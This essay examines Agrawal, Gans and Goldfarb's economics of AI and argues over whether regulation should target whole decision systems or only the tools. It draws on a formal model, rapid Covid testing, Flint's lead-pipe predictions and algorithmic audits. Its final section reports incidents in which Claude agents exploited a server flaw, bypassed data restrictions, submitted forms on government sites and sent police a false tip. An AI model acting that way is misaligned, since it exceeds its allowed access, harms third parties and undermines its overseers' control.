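# Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on regulating AI at the level of whole systems

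## The authors, their terms and what they say about regulation

*Power and Prediction: The Disruptive Economics of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2022 book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. They argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction, but that this transforms an industry only when people redesign the decisions around it. Such redesign tends to shift decision-making power from some people to others. The authors wrote mainly for managers, and the book is advertised on its website as a way for businesses to learn to spot disruption and prepare for it. Their remarks on law are few and scattered. Together, they bear on the choice AI regulators face between testing the predictive software itself (tool-level regulation) and examining the whole arrangement of people, rules and incentives in which somebody acts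 on the predictions (system-level regulation).

All three authors also work with start-ups through the Creative Destruction Lab, a non-profit programme that helps young science-based companies grow. Goldfarb said that Agrawal founded it in about 2012 (*Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, Technology Policy Institute podcast, October 2022), but *Power and prediction*, a University of Toronto interview with Goldfarb, names all three as co-founders. Gans is its chief economist and Goldfarb its chief data scientist. The first intake included Atomwise, which proposed to discover drugs with AI, and many other AI companies followed.

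The three openly list these posts, which give them a professional interest in the success of AI companies. That interest is relevant when they describe regulation as an obstacle. Agrawal told the journalist Katsomitros, in *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, that people are already dying because friction has slowed AI in health care, and the Lab exists to help the kind of company that meets this friction. Goldfarb also draws on the Lab for evidence. He reports that investors and mentors push founders to replace some human task at a measurable saving, while the biggest successes offer customers something new. He gives no count, so this is an informed impression from one programme.

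### A correction to the first book

In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treated AI as a fall in the cost of prediction and argued that better prediction makes human judgment more valuable. They still hold that view, but they had also thought a revolution was about to start. "We were wrong," they write in the preface to their next book, quoted in IET's *Book review Power and Prediction*. They first blamed the delay on a lack of digital data, but then the pandemic pushed everything online and most industries still looked much the same. "We had focused on the supply side and we underappreciated demand," Agrawal told Katsomitros. Firms quickly adopted only the AI that fit into their existing way of working.

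An example from the 2018 book shows the mistake. The authors imagined Amazon's recommendation engine growing so accurate that the company would ship goods before customers ordered them. Amazon patented the idea. According to the *Power and Prediction book summary*, a reader's chapter-by-chapter digest, the company has not adopted it because, besides better prediction, shipping first would require rebuilding much else, above all the handling of returns.

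Criticism from the economist Timothy Bresnahan helped to turn Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb towards systems. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, a later episode of the Justified Posteriors podcast, Goldfarb recalls that Bresnahan took him aside at a summer conference and said he hated one of their papers, because it analysed AI one task at a time and meaningful change does not happen that way. Goldfarb also admits that he had not foreseen how soon language and computer code would become prediction problems. *Power and Prediction* came out two weeks before ChatGPT, too early to correct this.

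### Prediction, judgment and rules

For Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, prediction is the use of information one has to generate information one lacks, as Gans puts it in IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence*. This is broader than forecasting, since a bank that flags a card payment as fraudulent is predicting even though the payment has already happened. A translation program also predicts when it estimates how a Spanish speaker would say an English sentence. Gans includes chatbots because they predict which chunk of words should come next.

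Judgment, the other ingredient of a decision, is how much each possible outcome matters. The 2018 book illustrates it with an umbrella. Let *p* be the probability of rain, *L* how much a person minds getting wet and *c* how much they mind carrying the umbrella. It makes sense to carry it when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. A forecast supplies only *p*, so two people with the same forecast can both be right to choose differently if their judgments differ. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent and *c* is 1, someone who minds getting wet ten times as much as carrying the umbrella should take it (0.3 × 10 = 3), and someone who minds it only twice as much should leave it at home (0.3 × 2 = 0.6).

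Goldfarb sometimes uses "judgment" more broadly. He described it to Katsomitros as knowing which predictions to make and what to do with them, including whether to deploy an AI at all and whether to keep a person in the loop. The difference matters for regulation because judgment in the broad sense belongs to whoever bought the forecasting tool and connected it to something, as well as to whoever sets the values of *L* and *c*, who alone has it in the narrow sense.

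Katsomitros raises the objection that people interpret predictions through their own biases, which many psychologists would say makes it impossible to separate prediction cleanly from judgment. Agrawal replies that AI forces an organisation to spell out objectives it could previously leave unclear. That is a fair answer about what designers must do, but it is less convincing about how a tired doctor uses a risk score. A second challenge is that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment too. Goldfarb accepts this in principle, but he thinks there are limits because values change and organisations leave much of what they want unsaid.

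Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "rule" to mean a decision that somebody makes in advance to avoid making it afresh each time. Rules save thought and make behaviour reliable, but following them means ignoring what people could have learned at the time. Social distancing was a rule because nobody knew who was infected, so everyone had to act as if anyone might be. People also build things that make rules easier to follow. The book's example is the airport, whose shops and lounges make the rule of arriving long before departure bearable. Better prediction of traffic and security queues would reduce the need for both the rule and the lounges.

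### Old factories, new motors

The book draws much of its argument from the history of electricity. Factories of the 1880s clustered their machines around a steam engine because power dissipated over distance. The first owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In *Power and Prediction*, a set of slides with the same title as the book, Goldfarb (2022) attributes their small savings to fewer drive shafts and less friction. Over the following decades, people realized that electricity let them put machines anywhere. Owners could then build light, single-storey plants in which materials went in at one end and products came out at the other. Gans adds that they could build these plants away from expensive city rents. The large gains in productivity came with the new layout. The promise of electricity was clear in the 1880s, but the median American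 factory did not have electricity until the 1920s.

The authors draw three terms from this history:

- A **point solution** improves an existing decision or procedure and leaves everything around it alone, like the motor in the steam engine's place.
- An **application solution** makes possible a new device or procedure that also works without other changes, like a machine with a motor of its own.
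- A **system solution** pays off only if other things change as well, like the factory laid out anew.

They differ in independence, meaning whether the improvement keeps its value when nothing else changes. Real cases can be hard to classify. Hospitals replaced the typists who transcribed radiologists' dictation with AI, and Goldfarb places this somewhere between a point solution and an application solution. The authors also don't always agree on when a system has changed. Goldfarb told the University of Toronto that AI had already disrupted advertising, but Gans said in November 2023 that no industry had yet been completely transformed.

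One precedent is not enough to establish a timetable for AI, and the authors do not want AI to take as long. Goldfarb hopes that understanding the delay will shorten it to ten years or less. Other technologies offer some support for the pattern. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* cites research on electronic medical records in American hospitals, where savings took several years to appear and depended on conditions outside the software. Six years after adoption, hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

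Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "system" in a very different sense from the "AI system" of official documents. The White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI systems as technologies that take in data and make predictions, and mentions the phrase "prediction machines". Legislation such as the European Union's AI Act also uses the term for the machine-based product. In a hospital that uses AI to sort patients on arrival, the AI system in the legal sense is the software that scores them. The economists' system also includes the triage desk, the staff who run the tests, the doctors who order them, and the rules on who pays and who is responsible for mistakes. An inspector could approve the software without learning anything about these other parts.

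### What the authors say about regulation

In much of what they say, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat law as one part of the system that has to change. According to the reader's summary, Chapter 8 of the book recommends rethinking health care from a blank slate, including privacy, liability, training and pay. Goldfarb makes the same point from experience. In 2020 the authors and several colleagues wanted Canadian workplaces to reopen by testing employees for Covid-19. By September they had settled on the rapid antigen test, which they count as a prediction tool although it contains no AI. The test was at first illegal to use in Canada, and then legal only if a health professional took a deep nasal swab, which no employer could arrange twice a week. Getting past such barriers took about a year. Twelve large companies eventually ran the scheme, and more than 2,000 organisations followed.

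Regulation can also affect which kinds of AI get built. Goldfarb told the University of Toronto that health-care developers look for incremental point solutions that need no approval. A tool that could replace a person in some medical process faces perhaps ten years and billions of dollars of review, so its makers release it as a home app with a warning that it is not real medical advice. If he is right, strict review pushes the tool into a setting with less supervision. He still wants rules that build trust in AI, and observes that inspections are part of why people step into a lift without a thought.

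Other parts of the book discuss what a regulator might examine. In Chapter 14, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb suggest that a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, could test machine decisions whose results nobody can foresee in every case. In Chapter 11, they argue that machines never decide anything, and only appear to when people have written their judgment into software beforehand. O'Reilly's *AI Bias and Systems*, the publisher's preview, shows that the epilogue, on bias, opens with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned within hours to post offensive tweets, and traces the problem to people, whose behaviour supplies the training data.

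These pieces fit together into an argument of four steps:

1. The effects of a predictive tool depend on the system around it.
2. Redesigning that system moves decision rights, meaning the authority to make particular decisions.
3. Responsibility for an outcome lies with whoever supplied the judgment.
4. Regulation should therefore examine the whole arrangement, including who decides and who answers for the result, as well as the tool.

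Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assert steps 1 and 2 themselves. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022) from their *Harvard Business Review* article *From prediction to transformation* (2022), they observe that decisions in one part of an organisation usually affect decisions in others. They had already built a formal model of this in 2021. The article's abstract adds that when predictions are extremely accurate, decision rights "will flow to where judgment is still needed". The claim covers only extremely accurate predictions, so a mediocre tool may not shift anyone's authority.

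Step 3 goes a little further than anything Goldfarb says. In the 2022 podcast he says that some human or team is always responsible for what people call a machine's decision, and that regulation should start by "understanding and allocating that responsibility". He limited this to prediction tools and set aside any future machine able to do nearly everything people do. But if the law has to allocate responsibility, supplying the judgment does not settle who bears it, and several parties may have supplied some. Goldfarb points out in the later podcast that a company choosing an AI vendor hands that vendor part of the decision about what matters.

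Step 4 is an inference that the authors do not state themselves. Goldfarb comes closest in his remark about allocating responsibility. That remark directs a regulator's attention to people before software, but the instruments he then names are incentives, criminal law and tort law, under which courts often examine an arrangement only after it has hurt someone. In the same conversation he favours holding medical AI to the standard of proof that drugs must meet, which is tool-level regulation. So a reader can accept that systems matter, that authority moves and that people remain responsible, and still prefer to test the tool and leave the rest to the courts. The case for system-level regulation also requires that a regulator can examine an arrangement of people and rules well and cheaply enough to prevent harm that those other methods would miss.

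## Why the effect of an AI tool depends on the decisions around it

In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) model mathematically how a predictive tool's effects depend on the system around it. Their model firm makes two decisions, and AI improves one of them. Depending on how the firm is organised, the same AI can bring a large gain, no gain or a loss. The paper is partly a reply to Bresnahan's criticism. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (2024). Its abstract refers to "inter-dependencies" between decisions, while the working paper refers to modularity.

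### A shop with two decisions

The running example is a retailer. One employee decides what to recommend to a customer and another decides what to stock. A recommendation is correct if it is the product that suits the customer best. The stocking decision is correct if it matches the recommendation, whatever that is. Both employees want the highest return for the firm, but the second cannot see what the first has chosen. Five quantities describe their situation:

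- **α** is the value of a correct recommendation on its own.
- **γ** is the value of having stock that matches the recommendation, even if the recommendation is poor.
- **β** is the value of getting both right when neither is worth anything without the other. It is greater than α + γ.
- **ρ** is the probability that the default action, recommending the most popular product to everyone, is correct.
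- **m** is modularity, from 0 to 1. It sets how much of the firm's return comes from the separate rewards α and γ, and how much from the joint reward β.

Amazon is close to the modular end. Its customers may buy an imperfect match because it is in stock and convenient, so Amazon benefits from stocking well even when its recommendations are mediocre. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes for its customers and posts them, is at the other end. If a customer returns a garment, the firm gains nothing from having bought and shipped it.

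Without AI, the first employee knows nothing about the particular customer and always recommends the bestseller. The second employee can count on this and stocks the bestseller. The recommendation is correct with probability ρ and the stock always matches it, so the firm's expected return is:

m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ

Now suppose the first employee gets a perfect predictor but has no way of telling the second employee what it predicts. Every recommendation is correct, which earns α in full. But the recommendations now vary, and the second employee has to guess them. The best guess is still the bestseller, because there are so many other products that any one of them is very unlikely. The stock therefore matches only when the bestseller happens to be right:

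m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ

The last term does not change, because the joint reward requires both decisions to be right, and without communication that still happens only when the bestseller is the right product.

Finally, let the first employee send a message whenever the prediction differs from the default. Both decisions are then right every time:

m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β

The firm must subtract (1 − ρ)c from this, where c is the cost of a message and 1 − ρ is how often somebody has to send one.

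To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, let ρ = 0.6, α = 4, γ = 3 and β = 10, leaving out the cost of messages.

| | Modular firm (m = 1) | Non-modular firm (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.4 | 6 |
| Perfect predictor, no communication | 5.8 | 6 |
| Perfect predictor with communication | 7 | 10 |

In the modular firm, the predictor alone adds 1.6 through better recommendations but subtracts 1.2 through mismatched stock. The non-modular firm gains nothing from the predictor until its employees communicate, and then it gains more than the modular firm ever can. The non-modular firm should be willing to pay up to 10 for each message, and the modular firm no more than 3.

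Swapping two of the values gives α = 3 and γ = 4. In the modular firm, following the perfect predictor without communication now lowers the return from 5.8 to 5.4, because mismatched stock costs more than better recommendations bring in. A firm free to ignore the predictor would do so. In general, a firm without communication should follow the predictor only if α is greater than γ.

The condition becomes harder to meet as more decisions depend on the first. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level*, an unfinished draft by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2020), allows for any number of supporting decisions. If the people making them always know how to match the first decision, the value of that decision has to exceed the combined value of all the matches. With α = 4 and γ = 3, the predictor is worth following when one other decision depends on the first (4 is more than 3) but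 not when two do (4 is less than 6). A firm could therefore start to lose from a tool that used to help it, just because a second department had come to rely on the old default.

### What a regulator can take from the model

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's paper is about adoption, but regulators can infer from it that accuracy alone does not determine a tool's effect. The predictor would get a perfect score on a laboratory test in every case above, yet its effect on the firm ranges from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 4.

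The model leaves out much of what regulators worry about. It counts only the firm's own return, so a recommendation that injures the customer is as good as any other that earns the same. Both employees share one aim, whereas real departments compete for budgets and software vendors have different interests. The AI's prediction in the model is also always correct. Agrawal and colleagues say that allowing for errors would complicate the model without changing its lessons, but in their 2020 draft they say that errors make AI riskier to rely on and more disruptive to other decisions. The main purpose of testing a tool is to find its errors, and the tool in this model makes none. The model can therefore show that testing the tool is not enough, but not that testing matters less than examining how the decisions around it are arranged.

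### Rapid tests in Canadian workplaces

The Covid-19 testing programme that the three economists helped to set up offers a practical check, because much of what changed during the programme was the arrangement around the test. In *Large-scale implementation of rapid antigen testing system for COVID-19 in workplaces*, Rosella, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2022) reported that laboratory tests confirmed the positive results of 473 workers without symptoms. False alarms were rare, with only about one rapid test in 4,300 positive when the laboratory test was negative. That figure does not show how many infected people tested negative and went to work.

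The prediction was of little use until employers and officials had made several other decisions. The CDL Rapid Screening Consortium's *Final Report* (2023) describes a pilot, from November 2020 to April 2021, that moved from costly workplace screening by health professionals towards tests that people took themselves, including at home. Managers needed access to results to send infected people home, and workers worried about who would see their data. Employers also had to report cases to federal, provincial and regional authorities, whose rules varied. Goldfarb told the Technology Policy Institute that a lack of sick pay was another obstacle, because nobody without it wants to be told to stay at home.

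Joining the programme became much easier as the organisers solved these problems. They eventually reduced their 900-page operating manual to a two-page guide. According to the Government of Canada (2021), new organisations at first needed 10 to 14 weeks to join, and later as little as three. The programme had only 87 businesses by the end of July 2021, and most of the other organisations joined between then and March 2022.

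Timing also mattered. *Economic evaluation of COVID-19 rapid antigen screening programs in the workplace*, a separate modelling study, found that testing workers twice a week was worth its cost only if the programme started early in a surge of infections. The study assumed that everyone in a participating workplace kept to the testing schedule, so a real programme might have done worse.

The consortium's evidence of benefit is weaker than its evidence of growth. It estimates that detecting a case prevented 2.6 further infections on average, but it based this on a calculation of how the virus spreads, not on a comparison with workplaces that did no testing.

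The story supports the claim that a tool's effects depend on the decisions around it. But it complicates the conclusion that regulators should therefore examine whole arrangements, because regulators who look beyond the tool can still make bad rules. The early requirement that a health professional take the swab was a rule about the arrangement, and it helped to keep the test out of workplaces.

### Why AI did not replace radiologists

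Radiologists read medical images, and pattern recognition is one of the things AI does best, so early forecasts had them becoming obsolete. In October 2022 Goldfarb gave three reasons why this had not happened:

1. No AI could make all the predictions from images that radiologists make.
2. Medical technologies take five to ten years to win approval, and the promise of AI in radiology had been obvious for only about six.
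3. People tend not to fire themselves, and radiologists decide how radiology departments work.

Radiology is a weaker example of a good tool in the wrong system than it first appears. The first reason, which Goldfarb thought might be the most important, concerns the tool rather than the system. It is also the reason most likely to be out of date, because AI has improved since 2022. The second concerns regulation, but mostly regulation of the tool. Only the third concerns the decisions around the tool, and Goldfarb calls the evidence for it suggestive.

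The third reason does fit what happened to the typists who transcribed radiologists' dictation, since they had no say over the workflow. Goldfarb notes that the transcription room has disappeared from the floor plans of radiology departments, along with the room for developing film. His interviewer, Scott Wallsten, pointed out that demand for medical scribes had grown over the same period, so some of the typists may have found similar work elsewhere. Goldfarb had no figures on this.

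Transcription was also easy to replace because little else depended on it. In their 2020 draft, Agrawal and colleagues describe it as modular, since it is simple to separate from the rest of a radiologist's work and the radiologist can quickly see and correct any mistakes.

### Bresnahan's rival expectation

In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), Bresnahan observes that the large commercial uses of AI were user interfaces and systems that match consumers with products. He expects AI to spread mainly through uses like these. Amazon's recommendation engine shows why they came first. A better engine changes what shoppers see but not how the company takes payment or delivers goods. The stakes are also low, since a shopper who dislikes a suggestion can ignore it. Bresnahan predicts that other organisations will adopt AI only if they first become more modular.

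The model partly supports Bresnahan's view. If employees cannot communicate, the predictor helps only to the extent that the firm is modular, and adopting it can make a more modular structure worthwhile. When the firm can reorganise, Bresnahan would separate the decisions so that a change in one does not disturb the others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply that the firm can keep the decisions closely connected and improve communication, and that this brings the largest gains. They add that a machine's prediction is easier to communicate than a human hunch.

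This disagreement affects how much regulators can learn by testing an AI tool on its own. If Bresnahan is right, most AI will be used in self-contained settings, where such a test shows much of what the tool will do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's view implies that the test will show the least about the most valuable uses.

There is more evidence that reorganisation matters than about which kind will succeed. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (general-purpose technology), finds that early AI succeeded where firms did not first need to digitise their operations, and that every path to wider use includes that step. At an August 2024 panel, recorded in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that only about 6 per cent of American companies had an AI application that management had heard of, and that these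 companies had already been through a digital transformation. The 6 per cent figure is now more than two years old.

Another panellist, the economist Carol Corrado, offered a different explanation for slow adoption. A firm can copy a competitor's technology almost for free, but it can't copy the private data that makes the technology useful, so it has to gather its own. If that is the main obstacle, redesigning decisions will not remove it.

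McElheran (2026) finds that American manufacturers that adopt AI tend to suffer losses at first and then grow faster than others, if they survive the initial dip. Young firms do better than old ones, and the design of the production process affects the results. These findings are what one would expect if firms have to rebuild old routines around the tool, but they fit the kind of rebuilding Bresnahan describes as well as the kind Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe.

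### Tools that need no redesign

Many tools do good or harm as soon as people start using them. Goldfarb cites research on an AI that tells taxi drivers where to find passengers. The tool narrowed the gap between mediocre drivers and the best ones by 14 per cent, and nobody had to redesign the taxi business. The hospital typists lost their jobs although the radiologists' workflow stayed much the same. A credit-scoring tool that has learned from past human decisions to discriminate can also harm applicants from the day a bank installs it.

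One answer is that a gain in one task often leads to a smaller gain in the final result. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* by Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for colleagues to review it. This is a reason to doubt large claims about productivity, but it doesn't apply to the rejected loan applicant, who is harmed even if nothing else at the bank changes.

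The objection therefore narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. A tool's effects can depend on the decisions around it even when nobody needs to change those decisions. The taxi tool worked at once because each driver could act on the prediction alone, much like the modular firm in the model. For such tools, a regulator may learn most of what matters by testing the software, but testing won't reveal whether people are using it that way. Automatic transcription is low-risk as long as a radiologist reads the text before anyone acts on it. If a hospital sent the same text straight to the software that schedules treatment, a mistyped word could reach the patient.

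## Who decides, and who is responsible, when a machine makes the prediction

A loan officer who works without software makes both the prediction and the judgment, usually without noticing that they are separate. Software that estimates the chance of default takes over only the prediction. Someone still has to judge how much a bad loan matters, but that person need not be the loan officer and can decide before any application arrives. For example, a committee at head office can choose in January the highest chance of default the bank will accept, and that cut-off then determines the outcome of every application until December.

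When a machine makes the prediction, people can make the judgment separately, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call decoupling prediction from judgment. According to *Power and Prediction; Disruptive Economics of AI* (2023), a reader's extracts from their book, they argue that decoupling can move a decision from people who judge each case as it comes to people who work out beforehand what matters. The software can refer cases that are too unclear to settle in advance to a person, which the book calls judgment by exception. Whoever defines the exceptions then controls how much authority that person keeps. Writing judgment into software also lets it cover more cases, because a cut-off can be applied to any number of them and a manager can consider only so many in a day.

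*Power and Prediction* gives four criteria for assigning the right to make a decision: information, skills, incentives and coordination. Roughly, an organisation should consider who knows most about the case, who can judge it well, who has reason to get it right, and who can fit the decision to the others that depend on it. A machine that makes predictions mainly affects the first criterion. Once head office can see the same score as a branch, the branch's local knowledge matters less, although the other three criteria may still be reasons to leave the decision with the branch.

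### The warehouse example

Goldfarb illustrated the shift in who decides to the Technology Policy Institute with press reports that Amazon was automatically firing warehouse workers. He said that much of the story was untrue, but he took it as reported for the sake of argument. Previously, managers in each warehouse decided whom to dismiss. Then somebody at headquarters, who did not trust those managers, built a tool to measure every worker's productivity and chose a score below which a worker would receive a dismissal email. On Goldfarb's account, a person at headquarters, not a machine, fired the workers, by taking the decision away from the local managers and making it for all the warehouses.

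The judgment lies in choosing the cut-off, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Let *p* be the tool's estimate of the probability that a worker will keep underperforming, *L* the cost to the firm of keeping such a worker, and *c* the cost to the firm of dismissing one who would have done well. Dismissal makes sense for the firm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* / (*L* + *c*). If headquarters thinks the two mistakes are equally costly, the cut-off is 0.5. A local manager who knows how long it takes to train a replacement might think *c* is four times as large as *L*, which gives a cut-off of 0.8. A worker with a *p* of 0.6 would then be dismissed under headquarters' cut-off but not the manager's, even though both accept the same prediction. Neither cut-off accounts for the worker's losses from dismissal, unless the law or a union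 makes the firm count them.

Goldfarb did not recommend the arrangement. When his interviewer, Scott Wallsten, asked whether it would be an improvement, he said there were many reasons to think it would not be, and that Amazon had probably reached the same conclusion. The example therefore illustrates how authority could move but is not evidence of how often this happens.

### Flint's lead pipes

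A better-documented case is Flint, Michigan, where lead from old pipes got into the drinking water after the city changed its water supply in 2014 without proper corrosion control. The city's records did not reliably show which homes had lead pipes, and digging up a single pipe cost thousands of dollars. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe the model they built to estimate the probability that each home had lead pipes, using facts such as its age and value, and to update the estimates after each round of digging.

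By Goldfarb's account, about 80 per cent of excavations found lead while the city followed the model. The share fell to about 20 per cent after politicians overrode the model, then rose to 70 per cent after a judge ordered the city to follow the predictions. His account can be checked against *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), an article by Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic* republished in Route Fifty, and *Getting the Lead Out* (2020), a later analysis by Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, three of the model's developers.

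| | Goldfarb | Published records |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2017, increasingly guided by the model | about 80% | 70% overall (6,228 of 8,833 homes), and above 80% in the last few months |
| 2018, without the model | about 20% | 15% (1,567 of 10,531 homes by mid-December) |
| 2019, with the model again | about 70% | nearly back to the level before 2018 |

The numbers are roughly right, though 80 per cent describes the programme's best months and 20 per cent overstates the result for 2018. Goldfarb's account of the ending is less certain. Webb and colleagues write that a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obliged the city to return to the model, but they also cite a local headline that Flint had agreed to do so. In January 2019 Route Fifty described negotiations between the city, the state, the environmental group and the contractor. That looks more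 like an agreement reached under legal pressure than a judge overruling a mayor.

The model did not get worse in 2018, so an inspector who tested only the model would have passed it in both years. Its developers expected crews to find lead in about 80 per cent of digs in the city's Fifth Ward, and between January and August crews found it in 156 of 163. Over the same months, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward, where the model predicted little lead, and found it at 46.

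The people choosing where to dig had changed. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted the new contractor, AECOM, to work in every ward and later to excavate every house on the chosen blocks, because residents complained that crews had done a neighbour's house and not theirs. The handover to AECOM was also a cause, although Goldfarb's version suggests that only politicians were. AECOM signed its contract in late December 2017, after the previous manager's had ended, so the two teams never overlapped. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, sent AECOM's project manager five emails and got no reply. The project manager said his company had only a map of likely areas, while Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address.

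The mayor and the researchers also wanted different things. Abernethy and colleagues designed their procedure to replace as many hazardous pipes as possible on a limited budget. That aim is a judgment, and a city that follows the procedure accepts it along with the predictions. Weaver put more weight on giving every household certainty, including those whose pipes turned out to be copper, but families with lead pipes had to wait in the meantime. Webb and colleagues give figures for the cost of this approach. A replacement cost $5,000 and a dig that found nothing to replace cost $3,000, so if *r* is the share of digs that find lead, each replaced pipe costs 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1) dollars, or $5,750 when *r* is 80 per cent and $22,000 when it is 15 per cent.

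The mayor's choice removed less lead, and Goldfarb treats it as simply worse. A 2017 legal settlement had already committed the city to removing lead, and that settlement, more than the model's accuracy, gave the researchers' aim priority over the mayor's. Flint therefore only partly supports the claim that prediction moves authority. The researchers had by far the best information, but the mayor could still ignore them. The model did give the mayor's critics proof. The environmental group and its allies asked Schwartz's team to analyse the 2018 digs (Michigan Public, 2019), and the team could compare the results with its earlier predictions.

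### Finding the responsible people

Goldfarb does not explain when a regulator who has identified the responsible people should use incentives, tort law (under which injured people sue for compensation) or criminal law. Flint is an example of incentives. The state reimbursed the city for the digging and announced it would suspend payments because the city had stopped giving priority to homes likely to have lead. In the warehouse story, an unlawfully dismissed worker would have a claim against the firm whether a manager or a program sent the email. Criminal law might matter if somebody had deliberately designed the score to get rid of workers who complained.

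Starting from the people responsible rules out the excuse that the computer did it. This approach works less well when several people each supply part of the judgment, as in Flint, where the mayor set the priorities, the contractor drew the zones and a project manager left emails unanswered. The problem is manageable within a single firm, because an employer is usually liable for what its staff do at work, but it is harder when the judgment is split between companies.

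Generative AI makes that common. In mid-2025, the host of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's podcast *Canada's Economy, Explained* asked Goldfarb whether systems that write strategies and software had blurred the line between prediction and judgment so much that prediction needed redefining. "Bluntly, no," he replied. In his view, a firm that automates work with a language model moves the judgment to people at vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide what good output looks like. He added that those people may not be in Canada, which is awkward for a Canadian regulator who wants to hold them responsible. He also praised American authorities for acting against people who use AI to break existing laws.

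This answer keeps the 2022 framework intact, but the vendor's judgment is very general. The vendor's staff may decide that a good summary of a medical record is short and accurate, without knowing that one hospital will use the summaries to choose which patients to send home. A missed detail matters much more for that use than in a summary for the archive. The hospital has to judge for itself how much such a detail matters, and may not realise that it needs to.

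### Explanation, audit and bias

Holding people responsible for a decision requires finding out why it was made. Some proposed laws would require software to produce an explanation with each prediction. Goldfarb thinks such explanations are largely a fiction, since a model can have thousands of parameters and a readable explanation will include two or three factors. That may be good enough for somebody who was refused credit after missing six card payments. He guesses that it works for 30 to 70 per cent of people, but it fails for those in unusual circumstances, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

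Goldfarb prefers an audit after the fact, for decisions important enough to justify the expense. If a woman suspects a lender's model of discriminating against women, an investigator can run the model again on altered applications and see whether the predictions change. The investigator needs a hypothesis to test, and the lender must have kept the model. Wallsten compared such audits to the meetings where hospital doctors review deaths and complications, and Goldfarb agreed.

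Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, support this kind of audit but would require firms to keep much more than the model. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the training program that produced it from past data. Changing "female" to "male" on an application may not change the score because gender is not among the model's inputs but something correlated with it is. To detect this, an investigator needs to know whose records the firm trained on, which facts about them it included and what outcome it chose to predict.

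Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force that uses software to rank job applicants. If the designers train it to predict how many arrests each applicant would make, the force will get different recruits than if they train it to predict rapport with the community. A human recruiter who wants "good officers" may never reveal, or even know, which of the two matters more, but the software's designers have to specify it. With full records of the training, an auditor could repeat it to see whether the designers had settled for a less accurate model that happened to hurt one group. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules on storing and accessing such records, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

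The epilogue of *Power and Prediction* argues that bias is easier to detect and correct in algorithms than in people. The argument about detection is strong where records exist, since people conceal their motives and often do not know them, and nobody can rerun last year's job interview with a different candidate. The case for correction is weaker. Goldfarb cites Flint, where the city's policy on digging up pipes became hard to defend once everybody could see that it was digging in the wrong places. He expects the same to happen with discrimination. Wallsten objected that Flint had an unusually clear outcome. A crew finds out what a pipe is made of when it digs the pipe up, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

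Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. A firm that has never hired women has no data on how women perform there. If it has hired some and treated them badly, the software may correctly predict that women will do less well, but it cannot predict what would happen if the firm treated them better. An audit of the software could trace the low scores to the data, but the remedy would be to change the workplace. An audit also doesn't settle what happens after the software produces a score. Records can show when a manager overrode the score, but the manager's reasons are as hard to establish as ever.

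### AI agents

In October 2022 Goldfarb claimed that no machine makes decisions, and that this would remain true of the technology of the next five or ten years, perhaps longer. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions such as browsing websites and running code, have made that claim harder to defend well within that period.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department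 a tip about a homicide, describing a sighting it could not have made.

In the warehouse story, somebody chose the score that led to dismissal, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have considered whether its model should send the police a false tip. The company can still be held responsible because it had control. It trained the model and gave it access to the web, and it could take that access away. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it has since done so for internal evaluations. Control is a better reason than the one Goldfarb gives for language models generally, which is that a company's staff supply the judgment when they train the model. Anthropic calls the action unintended, and it is a stretch to describe an outcome nobody wanted as somebody's judgment about what matters. Goldfarb's conclusion that people are responsible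 still holds, but it has to cover what they could have prevented as well as what they decided.

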